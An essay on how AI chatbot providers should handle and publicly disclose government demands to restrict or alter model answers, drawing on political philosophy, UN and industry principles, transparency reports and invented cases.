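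Raz's critics also argue that being right is not enough to give someone the right to command. Stephen Darwall gives the example of a financial adviser whose client would do better by following every instruction. The client may be foolish to ignore the adviser but is not accountable to the adviser for doing so. Thomas Christiano imagines George, who opposes the Nazis but agrees to run one of their weapons factories because he knows he is bad at the job and will slow production. George serves his own aims best by following Nazi orders, but it would be perverse to conclude that the Nazis have authority over him.

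A provider that obeys a dictatorship because being blocked would leave its users worse off is in a position a little like George's. Compliance may be the best choice available, but that doesn't mean the regime had a right to ask. Christiano's example also suggests that Raz's test works only in a reasonably just system, though even a terrible government can have authority in some areas, such as traffic rules. That authority would cover the monarchy's flood warning.

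Rondel (2012) argues in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that Raz's theory cannot explain democratic authority. He has a point, since people often think they should accept a vote they lost even when they believe the majority was wrong. Raz's test is therefore better for judging whether a state is likely to be right about a particular danger than for settling who should decide questions of values. On those questions, an elected legislature has a stronger claim to decide than an expert agency or a company.

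### Companies as rulers of speech

When a provider receives a request, its own staff have to apply these arguments. *Free Speech Is a Triangle* (Balkin, 2018) gives the best-known account of how this affects free speech. It adds the companies that own the digital infrastructure to the older picture of a state and the people it might censor. States now pressure the companies, the companies govern the speakers, and the speakers can sometimes influence both through protest.

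Lawyers call it collateral censorship when a state pressures one party to control another's speech. A company under this pressure will usually remove too much, because it loses little by silencing a few speakers, but repeated penalties for what other people write could ruin it. Balkin makes an exception for newspapers and book publishers, which have an interest in defending what they publish. An AI provider's incentives are probably closer to a platform's than to a newspaper's, because it has no reporter who will fight for a story.

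Balkin also describes a cycle in which companies build better tools for monitoring and filtering, and governments then press them to use those tools. So even a topic filter that a provider builds to enforce its own safety rules gives an interior ministry more reason to press that provider.

Letting companies refuse government requests more often would leave them governing speech themselves. Balkin compares the big social networks to a nineteenth-century autocratic state that protects basic freedoms and responds to public opinion only in limited ways. When he wrote, their rules were mostly opaque, and companies waived them when convenient, often for powerful people, while ordinary users seldom got a hearing. In a later article, *Free Speech Versus the First Amendment* (2023), Balkin adds that when the interests of companies and users conflict, First Amendment rights are likely to benefit the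 companies. A provider's right to ignore a government would therefore not give its users any rights against the provider.

He does not want courts to treat the companies like governments. He proposes more competition, fair procedures for users, and a requirement that social media companies act as "information fiduciaries", with duties to the people whose data they hold, much as a doctor has duties to patients. An AI provider with such duties would ask whether the user would be worse off without an answer, which is a better question than whether the ministry or the company would prefer to avoid giving one.

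Letting companies make the rules is dangerous too, but in a different way from state censorship. Users can switch chatbots far more easily than governments, and a state can still legislate if a company refuses its request. This favours refusing doubtful requests as long as there are several independent providers with different rules. The companies have been calling for regulation, but Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) compared the positions of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* and found varied proposals without clear rules.

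### What the UN principles ask of a company

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* are the main international standard for companies when a government and its people are in conflict. The UN Human Rights Council adopted the 31 principles unanimously in 2011. Under the principles, states have a duty to protect human rights, companies have a responsibility to respect them, and victims should have access to a remedy. The principles are not legally binding on companies, but investors and courts increasingly refer to them.

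Principle 23 deals with conflicts. Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 23* reproduces the text and the UN's commentary. Companies should:

- comply with all applicable laws and respect internationally recognised human rights wherever they operate;
- look for ways to honour the principles of those rights when they face conflicting requirements;
- treat the risk of causing or contributing to gross human rights abuses as a matter of legal compliance, wherever they operate.

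The commentary adds that when local conditions prevent a company from fully meeting its responsibility, the company should respect the principles as far as it can and be able to demonstrate its efforts. It also advises companies in difficult places, such as conflict zones, to consult credible independent experts.

A conflict in this sense arises only when a law requires a provider to act against its users' rights. If an official merely asks a provider to stop its chatbot from discussing some subject, the provider has no legal duty to comply, and the principles do not excuse it for agreeing.

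Laws that really do conflict with human rights are harder to deal with. Smit, Griffith and McCorquodale, in *When national law conflicts with international human rights standards*, interviewed company lawyers and others between 2017 and 2018 for the British Institute of International and Comparative Law. They distinguish a law that protects rights too weakly from one that requires a company to violate them. A company can satisfy a weak law and still follow the higher international standard, but it can't obey both when the law requires a violation. Smit and colleagues found the official guidance largely unclear on what to do in that case. According to the UN human rights office's own guide to the principles, such situations have no easy or standard answers.

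Some of the companies Smit and colleagues studied complied only partly, or kept a global policy with local exceptions. Others complied while lobbying for change, delayed, sued, or left the country. A few responses amounted to what the researchers call "responsible non-compliance", which means openly declining to follow the law. The OECD's guidelines are less permissive. They call on multinationals to honour human rights only as far as they can without breaking domestic law.

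The UN principles rule out both complicity in atrocities and doing nothing. Most crisis orders to an AI provider fall between those limits, where the principles require the provider to make an effort and show evidence of it, but do not determine the result.

### Two published procedures

The Global Network Initiative's *Implementation Guidelines* turn the argument from procedure into office routine, with some attention to rights. The Initiative, whose members include Google and Meta, wrote them for technology companies generally. When a government demands a restriction, a member should:

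- require officials to follow the country's own legal process, and ask for a written statement of the legal basis, signed by a named official;
- keep a record of any oral demand, which is acceptable where the law permits it or in an emergency;
- interpret both the demand and the authority's jurisdiction narrowly;
- seek clarification or changes if the demand looks overbroad or unlawful, ask human rights bodies or other authorities for help, and in suitable cases go to court.

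Members must also decide in advance how to respond if officials won't put a demand in writing or if they send it through a third party. They may not enter voluntary agreements that limit users' expression in ways that conflict with the Initiative's principles. A senior manager approves the procedures, and independent assessors examine each company every two years, although the assessments are confidential.

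The Global Network Initiative applied these rules to AI services in its 2025 policy brief but added little specific to AI. It said companies should document a government's intervention, assess its legality, legitimacy and necessity, interpret it narrowly, and contest it if it is disproportionate.

OpenAI (2026) sets out a shorter procedure in one section of a policy that mostly concerns user data. Since 1 January 2026, a government that wants OpenAI to remove or restrict content has had to write from an official email address, clearly explain the legal basis, and unambiguously identify the content. OpenAI decides whether to remove the content, and how much of it, after considering, "among other things", whether it breaks OpenAI's terms and usage policy, the legal basis of the demand, and the potential impact on affected users' human rights.

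OpenAI's policy is stricter about requests for user data than about requests concerning content. OpenAI hands over data only in response to valid legal process that is consistent with international human rights norms, or in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. For content, a legal basis is enough to start the assessment, human rights are one factor among several, and the section has no emergency route. Neither the Initiative's guidelines nor OpenAI's policy mentions training or system prompts, so a provider must work out how these documents apply to a model.

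### An order about a weapon in use

Suppose attackers in a democratic country have burned four commuter trains with the same home-made device. The interior minister, acting under the explosives law, sends every large provider a signed order to block for thirty days instructions for building the device. A court can review the order.

Every argument above supports complying with the order. Unlike the providers, the police know from the wreckage what the attackers used, and no provider wants to help with the next attack. The order meets the Initiative's requirements and probably OpenAI's too. OpenAI's usage policy already forbids help with making weapons, so ChatGPT should refuse such requests even without the order.

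It is hard to decide where the block should stop. OpenAI's requirement to identify the content fits this order poorly, as it did Brazil's election rule, because the order can only describe a subject. A passenger may want to know what the device looks like, and a nurse may need to know how to treat burns from its fuel. The Initiative's rule of narrow interpretation would protect both questions, but it would also help an attacker who asks about one component at a time. The guidelines do not explain how much extra danger a provider may accept to keep useful answers available.

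Suppose also that the minister phones before anyone has drafted the order. A company following the Initiative's guidelines could act on the call and record it. OpenAI's removal policy requires written requests, but its staff could treat the call as information and apply their own weapons rules, which apply in every country. That would be quicker and more useful than the formal process.

### A call about a march

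Suppose one of the minister's advisers phones the provider's local manager the evening before a march against fuel prices. He wants the chatbot to avoid the subject until things calm down. He cites no law and won't send an email.

Here the arguments favour refusal. The adviser holds no elected office, the march is a protest against his own government, and the call meets no formal requirement. The request fails both procedures, and agreeing to it would probably breach the Initiative's rule against voluntary agreements. It also fails Raz's test, because people who plan to march, or to avoid the march, gain nothing from a chatbot that won't discuss it.

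Two hours later a signed order arrives, citing a public order statute and demanding the same silence. It fixes most of the procedural defects, but the demand itself is no better. OpenAI would now assess the order's effect on human rights, and a member of the Initiative could ask for changes or sue. But the march starts at ten in the morning, and neither procedure settles whether the chatbot should stay silent while the company contests the order. If the company complied during the dispute, the ministry would get everything it wanted.

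The manager also lives in the city and may be arrested. The Initiative tells companies to protect their staff's safety and liberty when applying its principles, but it does not say how much silence that protection justifies. Providers can avoid some of this dilemma by giving only people outside the country the power to change a model.

The manager might also refuse the adviser but then suggest to head office that the chatbot should be "more careful" about unrest. The company would have made no agreement with anyone, and the procedures may never apply to the change because they begin with a government demand. The Chinese chatbot companies that restricted their products during the university entrance exam needed even less prompting.

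### A ban on casualty figures

The hardest case is a lawful order from an elected government. Suppose a country is at war, its parliament has made it a crime to publish any casualty figures except the army's, and its highest court has upheld the law. The communications regulator sends the provider a signed order to stop its chatbot from giving other figures to users in the country.

The arguments from elections and procedure favour complying. The argument from rights depends on whose deaths the figures count. An enemy can judge a unit's strength from its losses, and both Russia and Ukraine have kept most of their military losses secret. A count of dead civilians reveals much less about the army, and families may need it to decide whether to leave a town. The UN Human Rights Committee holds that states may not use secrecy laws to suppress information of legitimate public interest that does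 not harm national security. So the order is probably justified for unit losses but not for civilian deaths.

Raz's test gives a similar result. The army knows its losses better than any provider does and has good reason to hide some of them. It is a much worse judge of whether the public should learn how many civilians have died, especially if its own shells killed some of them.

The order is in writing, its legal basis is sound, the figures break no usage policy, and the effect on users is serious. OpenAI's policy lists these considerations but does not rank them, so staff could defend either complying or refusing. Under the Initiative's guidelines, a company would apply the ban only in that country and only to the figures, so the chatbot could still explain that other counts exist. The company might also sue, but the guidelines suggest choosing cases partly by likelihood of success and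 partly by severity. The highest court's ruling makes success unlikely, so a company that gave most weight to its chances would seldom challenge the worst laws.

The UN principles would change the answer if the army were massacring civilians and the secrecy were helping it to continue. The provider would then risk contributing to gross abuses, and must treat that risk as seriously as a breach of law. But it could learn this only from figures like those the order bans, so it should keep collecting independent counts even while it withholds them. In *The Operation of the GNI Principles*, the Global Network Initiative says that following its principles may lead a government to block a company's service. It does not tell members whether to enter or leave a country, and admits there are "no easy answers".

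Another gap in both procedures is that they cover only demands to remove or restrict content. This matters more for chatbots than for social networks, because the regulator could order the chatbot to give the army's figure as the true one, which could mislead users directly. A provider's policy should treat such an order as a separate kind of demand, with a much stronger presumption against complying. The provider might sometimes agree to withhold a number, but it should not state one it has good reason to think false.

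## What should be disclosed

AI providers already publish figures on government demands for information about their users. For January to June 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 demands for non-content data, 146 for content and 28 in emergencies. Non-content data includes a customer's name, email address and payment history. Content is what the customer typed or uploaded and what the model wrote back. The companies call all of these demands "requests", though most arrive as subpoenas or warrants.

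| Company and period | Non-content | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | Not posted by 23 July | Not posted by 23 July | Not posted by 23 July |

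The total number of demands OpenAI received across all three kinds grew about elevenfold in eighteen months, and it was 71 in the second half of 2024. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI handed over data for 146 of the 224 non-content demands, 62 of the 75 content demands and one of the ten emergency demands.

Anthropic had nothing to report for the first half of 2025. In the second half, it provided data in nine of 22 cases and received seven further demands to preserve records while investigators obtained legal papers. When Anthropic (2026) updated its transparency hub in July 2026, it reported banning 11.4 million accounts since January but gave no figures on government demands for those months.

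These numbers are useful to anyone worried about police reading their chats, but they don't show how often governments asked providers to change a model's answers. OpenAI has a written policy on demands to remove or restrict content but doesn't publish how many it receives. *Transparency & content moderation* lists blocking search results as one of OpenAI's enforcement measures and legal requirements as one of the factors it considers. It doesn't state how often a government was involved. Anthropic's hub has no category for demands to remove or restrict content either.

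Google counts government demands to remove content from 42 products, according to *Government Requests to Remove Content from Google* by Maynard, who worked on the company's transparency report for ten years. He names Web Search, YouTube, Maps, Blogger and Play, but it is unclear whether Gemini is among the others. Meta publishes some information about demands concerning posts on its social networks. Microsoft and xAI do not appear to count requests to change a chatbot's answers. X reports on demands about posts, so its totals may include the Turkish orders against Grok's replies, mixed in with orders about what people wrote.

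### What EU reports add

The DSA requires online services to report the orders they receive from national authorities. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* reports zero orders in 2025 for ChatGPT, its search function and the video tool Sora. OpenAI counts only legally binding orders under two articles of the DSA, so informal government requests would not be included.

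Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the features of Claude.ai that fall under the DSA. Anthropic notes that the official reporting templates do not always suit a service like this. EU officials designed them mainly for sites that host other people's posts.

Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) does not cover Gemini. In the first half of 2025 Google received 36 removal orders under the DSA, all about YouTube, and took a median of 17 days to act on them. Romania, which reran an annulled presidential election that May, sent 19 of them. The election might explain the number, but readers can't tell because Google gives no dates, and no subjects beyond "hate speech" and "other".

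ChatGPT will have to report more often from January 2027, when its duties as a very large search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) begin. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) counts 28 services in this tier, the DSA's strictest. But the definition of an order will stay the same, so informal government requests will still go unreported.

### Four questions to sixteen agencies

The Oversight Board tried to get the information from governments instead. Its freedom of information requests went to 16 agencies: six in Brazil, four each in India and the United Kingdom, and one each in Germany and South Africa. Asare-Kyei explains that the Board picked countries whose governments already make many demands of social media companies and whose information laws work reasonably quickly. It asked whether each agency had contacted the makers of language models to:

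- obtain users' prompts, or aggregate data about prompts;
- obtain the models' replies to users;
- ask that a model produce, or not produce, specific information;
- ask that a model reflect or promote particular opinions or factual claims, or avoid them.

The Board also asked for the legal justification and for examples, but no agency supplied the information. Twelve of the 16 replied that they did not have it or had no relevant policy: all those in Brazil and Germany, three of the four in India, and Britain's Home Office and communications regulator, Ofcom. South Africa's communications department sent no formal response.

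The other three declined. Britain's science and technology department said answering would cost more than the legal limit, and did not reply after the Board narrowed its request. London's Metropolitan Police had no policy and would neither confirm nor deny holding anything else, citing national security and criminal investigations among its reasons. India's Election Commission cited commercial confidence, trade secrets and intellectual property, and refused again on appeal.

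Most of the twelve may have told the truth. But one was India's information technology ministry, which issued the 2024 advisory on AI models and elections. Its officials may have thought the Board's questions covered only requests about particular answers. A reply of "no information" is therefore weak evidence that an agency has never tried to influence a chatbot. The Election Commission's reply is more suggestive of contact, since an agency with no contacts would have no trade secrets to protect, though officials sometimes cite every exemption they can.

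Freedom of information laws cover only the records that an agency keeps, so if an official phones a company and keeps no record of the call, the agency has nothing to release.

### What platforms learned to publish

Search engines and social networks have been reporting government demands for more than a decade. Google sorts the requesters into ten types, including police, the military, courts and officials acting on their own behalf. It also records the reason, with separate categories for electoral law, government criticism and disputed borders. For each item, it records what action it took, if any.

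Google also explains why it turns some demands down. Some do not identify what the government wants removed, and others are informal letters alleging defamation, which Google usually leaves to the courts. It has also received forged court orders, supposedly from Canada, the United States, India, Peru and Germany. An AI provider under pressure to act within the hour could easily mistake a forgery for a real order. Publishing the demand gives the court or ministry named in it a chance to disown it.

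Lumen, a research project at Harvard, publishes copies of takedown demands that companies choose to share. Google shares demands whether or not it complied. For government demands, it generally supplies the agency's name, the date, the country, the web addresses and the explanation, plus any attachments that are not confidential. When a legal removal affects a page of search results, a notice may appear at the bottom with a link to the copy on Lumen. Meta also sends some government and court orders, each with a summary of what it did, and prioritises those of greatest public interest.

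Lumen's weakness is that companies can stop contributing whenever they like. Of the 25 organisations on its list of contributors, 15 have stopped or paused, some because they closed down. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. Twitter stopped contributing in April 2023, four weeks before it restricted posts in Turkey.

The Santa Clara Principles set a higher standard of disclosure than most companies meet. A group of civil liberties organisations and academics launched them in 2018, and a broader coalition revised them in 2021. Twelve large companies have endorsed them, including Apple, Google and Meta. Under the principles, a company should report, for each country, how many demands state bodies made, which body made each one, and how many led to action. It should publish separate numbers for crisis periods such as the Covid-19 pandemic. It should also disclose any informal working arrangement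 with officials and tell affected users that a state was involved. It should publish the data regularly, ideally every quarter.

The coalition had posts and accounts in mind, and defined content as material that users create. A chatbot's answer does not fit that definition, so a provider could endorse the principles and still argue that they do not apply to its model.

The principles cover a kind of request that deserves more attention, in which officials ask a company to enforce its own rules instead of citing a law. Such requests are common, and the resulting removals look like ordinary company decisions. Automattic, which runs WordPress.com and Tumblr, received 171 government takedown demands in the first half of 2025. It removed material for breaking its own policies in 85 percent of cases, and solely because a government had asked in only 4 percent. Many of the policy removals were probably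 justified, but reporting only the 4 percent would have left out nearly all the removals that followed a government demand.

### An entry for every demand

A provider could adapt these practices by publishing an entry for each government order or request to change model behaviour or restrict availability. It should normally do so within days, because a half-yearly report is too slow for a filter that lasts from Thursday until an election on Sunday. Quick disclosure is feasible, since GitHub has posted takedown notices in a public repository in real time. Hendrix's *The Mythos Recall and the Global AI Sovereignty Debate* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced the export control directive on the evening it arrived, and Bernama's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model After US Government Request* (2026) reports that OpenAI was equally prompt about the limits on GPT-5.6.

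An entry should name the office that made the request, such as a ministry, a regulator or a candidate's campaign, but it rarely needs to name the individual who sent it. Google's category for officials acting on their own behalf is worth copying in elections, because a minister complaining about an answer on his own record has a personal interest in the change, unlike an election office correcting a date.

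The entry should give the legal basis, or state that the official offered none. A provider that counts only demands with a legal basis will miss most jawboning. The entry should also record any consequence the official mentioned, such as a fine or the loss of a licence or contract. Platforms' reports usually omit this, but a court would need it to judge whether an official made a threat.

Google can count the items it removes, because each demand lists web addresses. An AI provider's rule about a subject has no such list, and may affect ten answers or ten million. The provider should therefore publish the rule and say where it operates, for example in the system prompt, a filter or the list of blocked search sources. It can count how often a filter acted. For a change to the prompt or the training, it can ask the model the same set of questions before and after, and publish both refusal rates.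 The Oversight Board's test of ten models shows that this kind of testing is practical.

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its own apps, and other providers could do the same and date every change. Readers would then see any new instruction about a protest, provided the company also published versions of the prompt that it used in only one country.

Each entry should also state when the restriction starts and ends and where it applies, including in products that other companies build on the model. The provider should update the entry when the restriction ends, or explain why it has not ended by the stated date. The Oversight Board recommends that developers explain their safety measures to these business customers, who may otherwise not know why their own product has begun avoiding a subject.

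The record should include refusals too. Without them, nobody can work out how often a provider complies, and officials in one country can't see that a company turned down the same demand elsewhere. The public learned of one refusal in June 2026 because an official told Axios that Anthropic had declined the administration's request to delay its new models, as Lawfare noted.

### Telling the user

A chatbot should also disclose a restriction in the answer it affects. The Oversight Board wants users to receive a specific notice when a law, company policy, formal demand or informal pressure has led the model to refuse or has influenced its reply. The notice should identify the country and the restriction. In 2024, after the Board recommended it, Meta began telling users when it had removed their posts because of a government request.

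The app should insert this notice, not the model, because a notice is reliable only if fixed text appears whenever a particular filter or instruction applies. When the Board's researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for a flyer against Thailand's king, it replied that it could not violate lèse-majesté laws, which punish insults to royalty. Nobody outside Google knows whether Gemini had any such rule, so its reply is not a reliable disclosure.

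OpenAI promises to notify users before giving their records to a government, unless the law forbids it or the circumstances are exceptional. When a government wants content removed, OpenAI only "reserve[s] the right" to notify users. It could make the same promise for removals by editing one sentence of its policy.

A promise to notify also needs an outside check. In April 2026, EFF (2026) complained that Google had given a student's data to US Immigration and Customs Enforcement without warning him first, although no court had ordered secrecy. Google told Android Authority that it notifies users except under a legal order or in exceptional circumstances, but did not say whether either applied. A provider should therefore publish how often it withheld a notice and under which exception.

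### What officials should disclose

Governments should share the work of disclosure with companies. Under the Santa Clara Principles, governments should publish the demands they make, broken down by legal basis and covering local as well as national bodies. They should not stop companies from reporting demands unless the ban has a clear legal basis and is necessary and proportionate.

The free speech group FIRE has proposed a US disclosure law, the Social Media Administrative Reporting Transparency (SMART) Act. FIRE's *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech* explains that the Act would require federal officials to disclose their communications with online services, including chatbots, about content moderation. A similar duty would have required the 16 agencies the Board contacted to keep a record of the contacts it asked about.

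The proposal would need some changes to work well for AI. "Moderating content" describes taking down a post, and an official could argue that it doesn't cover asking for a new line in a system prompt. A law should cover any request to change what a model will answer, or who can use it. The bill also covers only federal officials, so it would not have applied to the Missouri attorney general's letters. FIRE suggests that states pass similar laws.

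Officials might respond to disclosure rules by warning companies less often. An exception for ordinary criminal investigations and a simple form that takes a few minutes would reduce that risk. An election office that corrects a polling date has no reason to hide it. A government that objects to hidden distortions in AI answers, as the Federal Trade Commission does, could begin by publishing the changes it has requested.

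### One invented entry

Suppose riots break out in Harn, a city in the invented country of Velden, four days before a general election. Rumours spread that polling stations are on fire, and forged notices appear online announcing that some have closed. The communications regulator phones an AI provider. The provider's entry might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who asked | Velden's communications regulator, by phone on 3 May and by email an hour later |
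| What it wanted | No answers to anyone in Velden about fires at polling stations until officials finish counting |
| Reason given | Preventing panic and further riots |
| Legal basis | None on the phone; section 12 of the Public Order Act in the email |
| Consequences mentioned | The caller brought up the provider's pending permit for a data centre |
| Response | Refused the ban; agreed to act against forged closure notices |
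| What changed | A line in the system prompt that sends questions about polling stations in Harn to the election commission's list; two websites with forged notices blocked as search sources |
| Where | Users in Velden; companies that build on the model received the text and could adopt it |
| Duration | 3 May to 8 May, removed on schedule |
| Effect | 41,000 answers carried the notice; of 200 test questions about the riots, the model refused 3 before the change and 4 during it |
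| Notice in the answer | "Velden's communications regulator asked us not to discuss fires at polling stations. We declined. Check the election commission's list before you travel." |
| Withheld | The caller's name; the addresses of the two websites, until 8 June |

The provider's staff could write this in an hour or two, since they would need most of the information anyway. A journalist could then ask the regulator for its email, a lawyer could check whether section 12 covers chatbots, and an opposition party could ask why a data centre permit came up in a call about public order. The regulator should be able to add a reply, because its staff may remember the call differently.

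The entry could also embarrass the provider. If the election commission's list was out of date, the system prompt sent people to the wrong place, and the public could see whose decision that was. If the provider had accepted the ban, its effect line might have shown 190 refusals out of 200.

### Requests that must stay secret

The strongest objection to disclosure is that some requests are secret for good reasons. If police learned about a new explosive from an informant, an entry published the next day could get the informant killed. In most cases the provider can reveal that a restriction exists and withhold the details, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the encryption weaknesses. Google already uses placeholder notices on Lumen for some demands it can't share in full.

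Secret government requests should become public on a fixed date. Anthropic reports US national security demands for user data after one year, and OpenAI notifies users about a data demand once a secrecy order expires. A provider could apply the same rules to requests to change a model's answers, and require a senior official to give written reasons for any extension.

Existing national security reports reveal little because US law makes companies give the number of demands in broad ranges. OpenAI's total for the second half of 2025 is "0-249" and Anthropic's for 2024 is "0-99". Both ranges include zero, so readers can't tell whether either company received any demands. Publishing a placeholder for each restriction would be far more informative.

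Some orders forbid even a placeholder. Google has a category for suppression orders, which may prohibit the recipient from revealing that they exist. A provider that receives one can challenge the secrecy in court, or comply and disclose the restriction when the order ends. Some companies have used a "warrant canary", a regular statement that they have received no secret order, which they drop when one arrives. Reddit's canary disappeared from its transparency report in 2016. Canaries are legally uncertain and work only once, so they are a poor substitute for a time limit on secrecy.

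Secrecy is much harder to justify for general rules, such as the unpublished US framework for reviewing new models, than for individual requests.

### People who want to get round a filter

Publishing a filter's rules can help people evade it. This is a problem for weapons and hacking, where a list of blocked phrases would show an attacker which words to avoid. A disclosure can name the blocked subject and leave out the phrases, much as Brazil's electoral court lets companies keep some technical details confidential.

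Lumen has dealt with a similar problem for years, because people could use a list of removed pages to find them. It generally shortens the web addresses in its copyright notices to the site's name and asks search engines not to index its pages. For sites likely to host material such as intimate images, it may give the full addresses only to affiliated researchers. AI providers could give researchers the same kind of access to the exact wording of a filter.

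The objection is much weaker when the restricted subject is political. Someone who rewords a question to find out what happened at a march is not an attacker, and a government that wants to hide the rule from them probably wants to hide the information too.

### Governments that take offence

A company may also fear punishment for disclosing a demand, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that this fear is reasonable. The risk is greater for local staff in countries where police can arrest them. Meta will not publish an order if doing so would probably endanger anyone, including its own employees, and AI providers should adopt the same exception.

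A provider's best protection against ordinary commercial retaliation, such as a delayed permit, is to publish every demand from every government in the same format, so that an official can't easily treat one entry as a personal attack. This works better if all the main providers do it, because a government that punished one would have to explain why it had left the rest alone. A legal duty to publish would work better still, since the provider could tell an angry minister that it had no choice. The DSA already imposes such a duty for formal orders.

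Some retaliation will happen anyway, and a small company that depends on one government's contracts might reasonably delay an entry until the contract is safe. But the fear of retaliation also shows why disclosure matters, because a company too frightened to admit that an official asked for something was probably too frightened to refuse.

### Counting phone calls

Government requests made by phone are hard to count because it is often unclear whether a call contained a request. An official may ask how a model handles questions about a strike, mention that the minister is concerned, and hang up without explicitly requesting anything. Companies also meet officials often about regulation, and a list of every conversation would be too long for anyone to read.

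A workable rule is to count a contact as a request when an official asks the company to change, keep or withhold something specific in a model's behaviour or availability. A warning without a request, such as a tip about a forged notice, would go in a separate column, and general talk about policy would not count. Staff would write a short note the same day with the date, the office, the request and any consequence the official mentioned. If they could not tell whether a remark was a request, they would record it as unclear.

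To avoid double counting in its reports on demands for user data, Apple counts a demand once even if it challenges or rejects the demand. It counts an amended demand as a new one. An AI provider could treat five calls about the same answer as one request, but should disclose the number of calls because repeated calls are a form of pressure.

The reported total will still be too low. Employees will forget calls, or decide that a friendly chat wasn't a request. It would help if officials kept records too, because each side would know that the other might report the same conversation, and a call that appeared in only one log would raise questions. Until governments accept a duty to keep such records, readers should treat a provider's total as a minimum.

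A log of government requests won't include changes that a company makes because it guesses what a government wants, as the Chinese chatbot companies apparently did during the university entrance exam. A provider can disclose these changes by listing every restriction that applies only in some countries or during certain events, whether or not anyone asked for it. The Santa Clara Principles already call for details of company rules that reflect local law. With such a list, a student in Shenzhen could have looked up why the chatbot had rejected a photograph and when it would accept photographs again.
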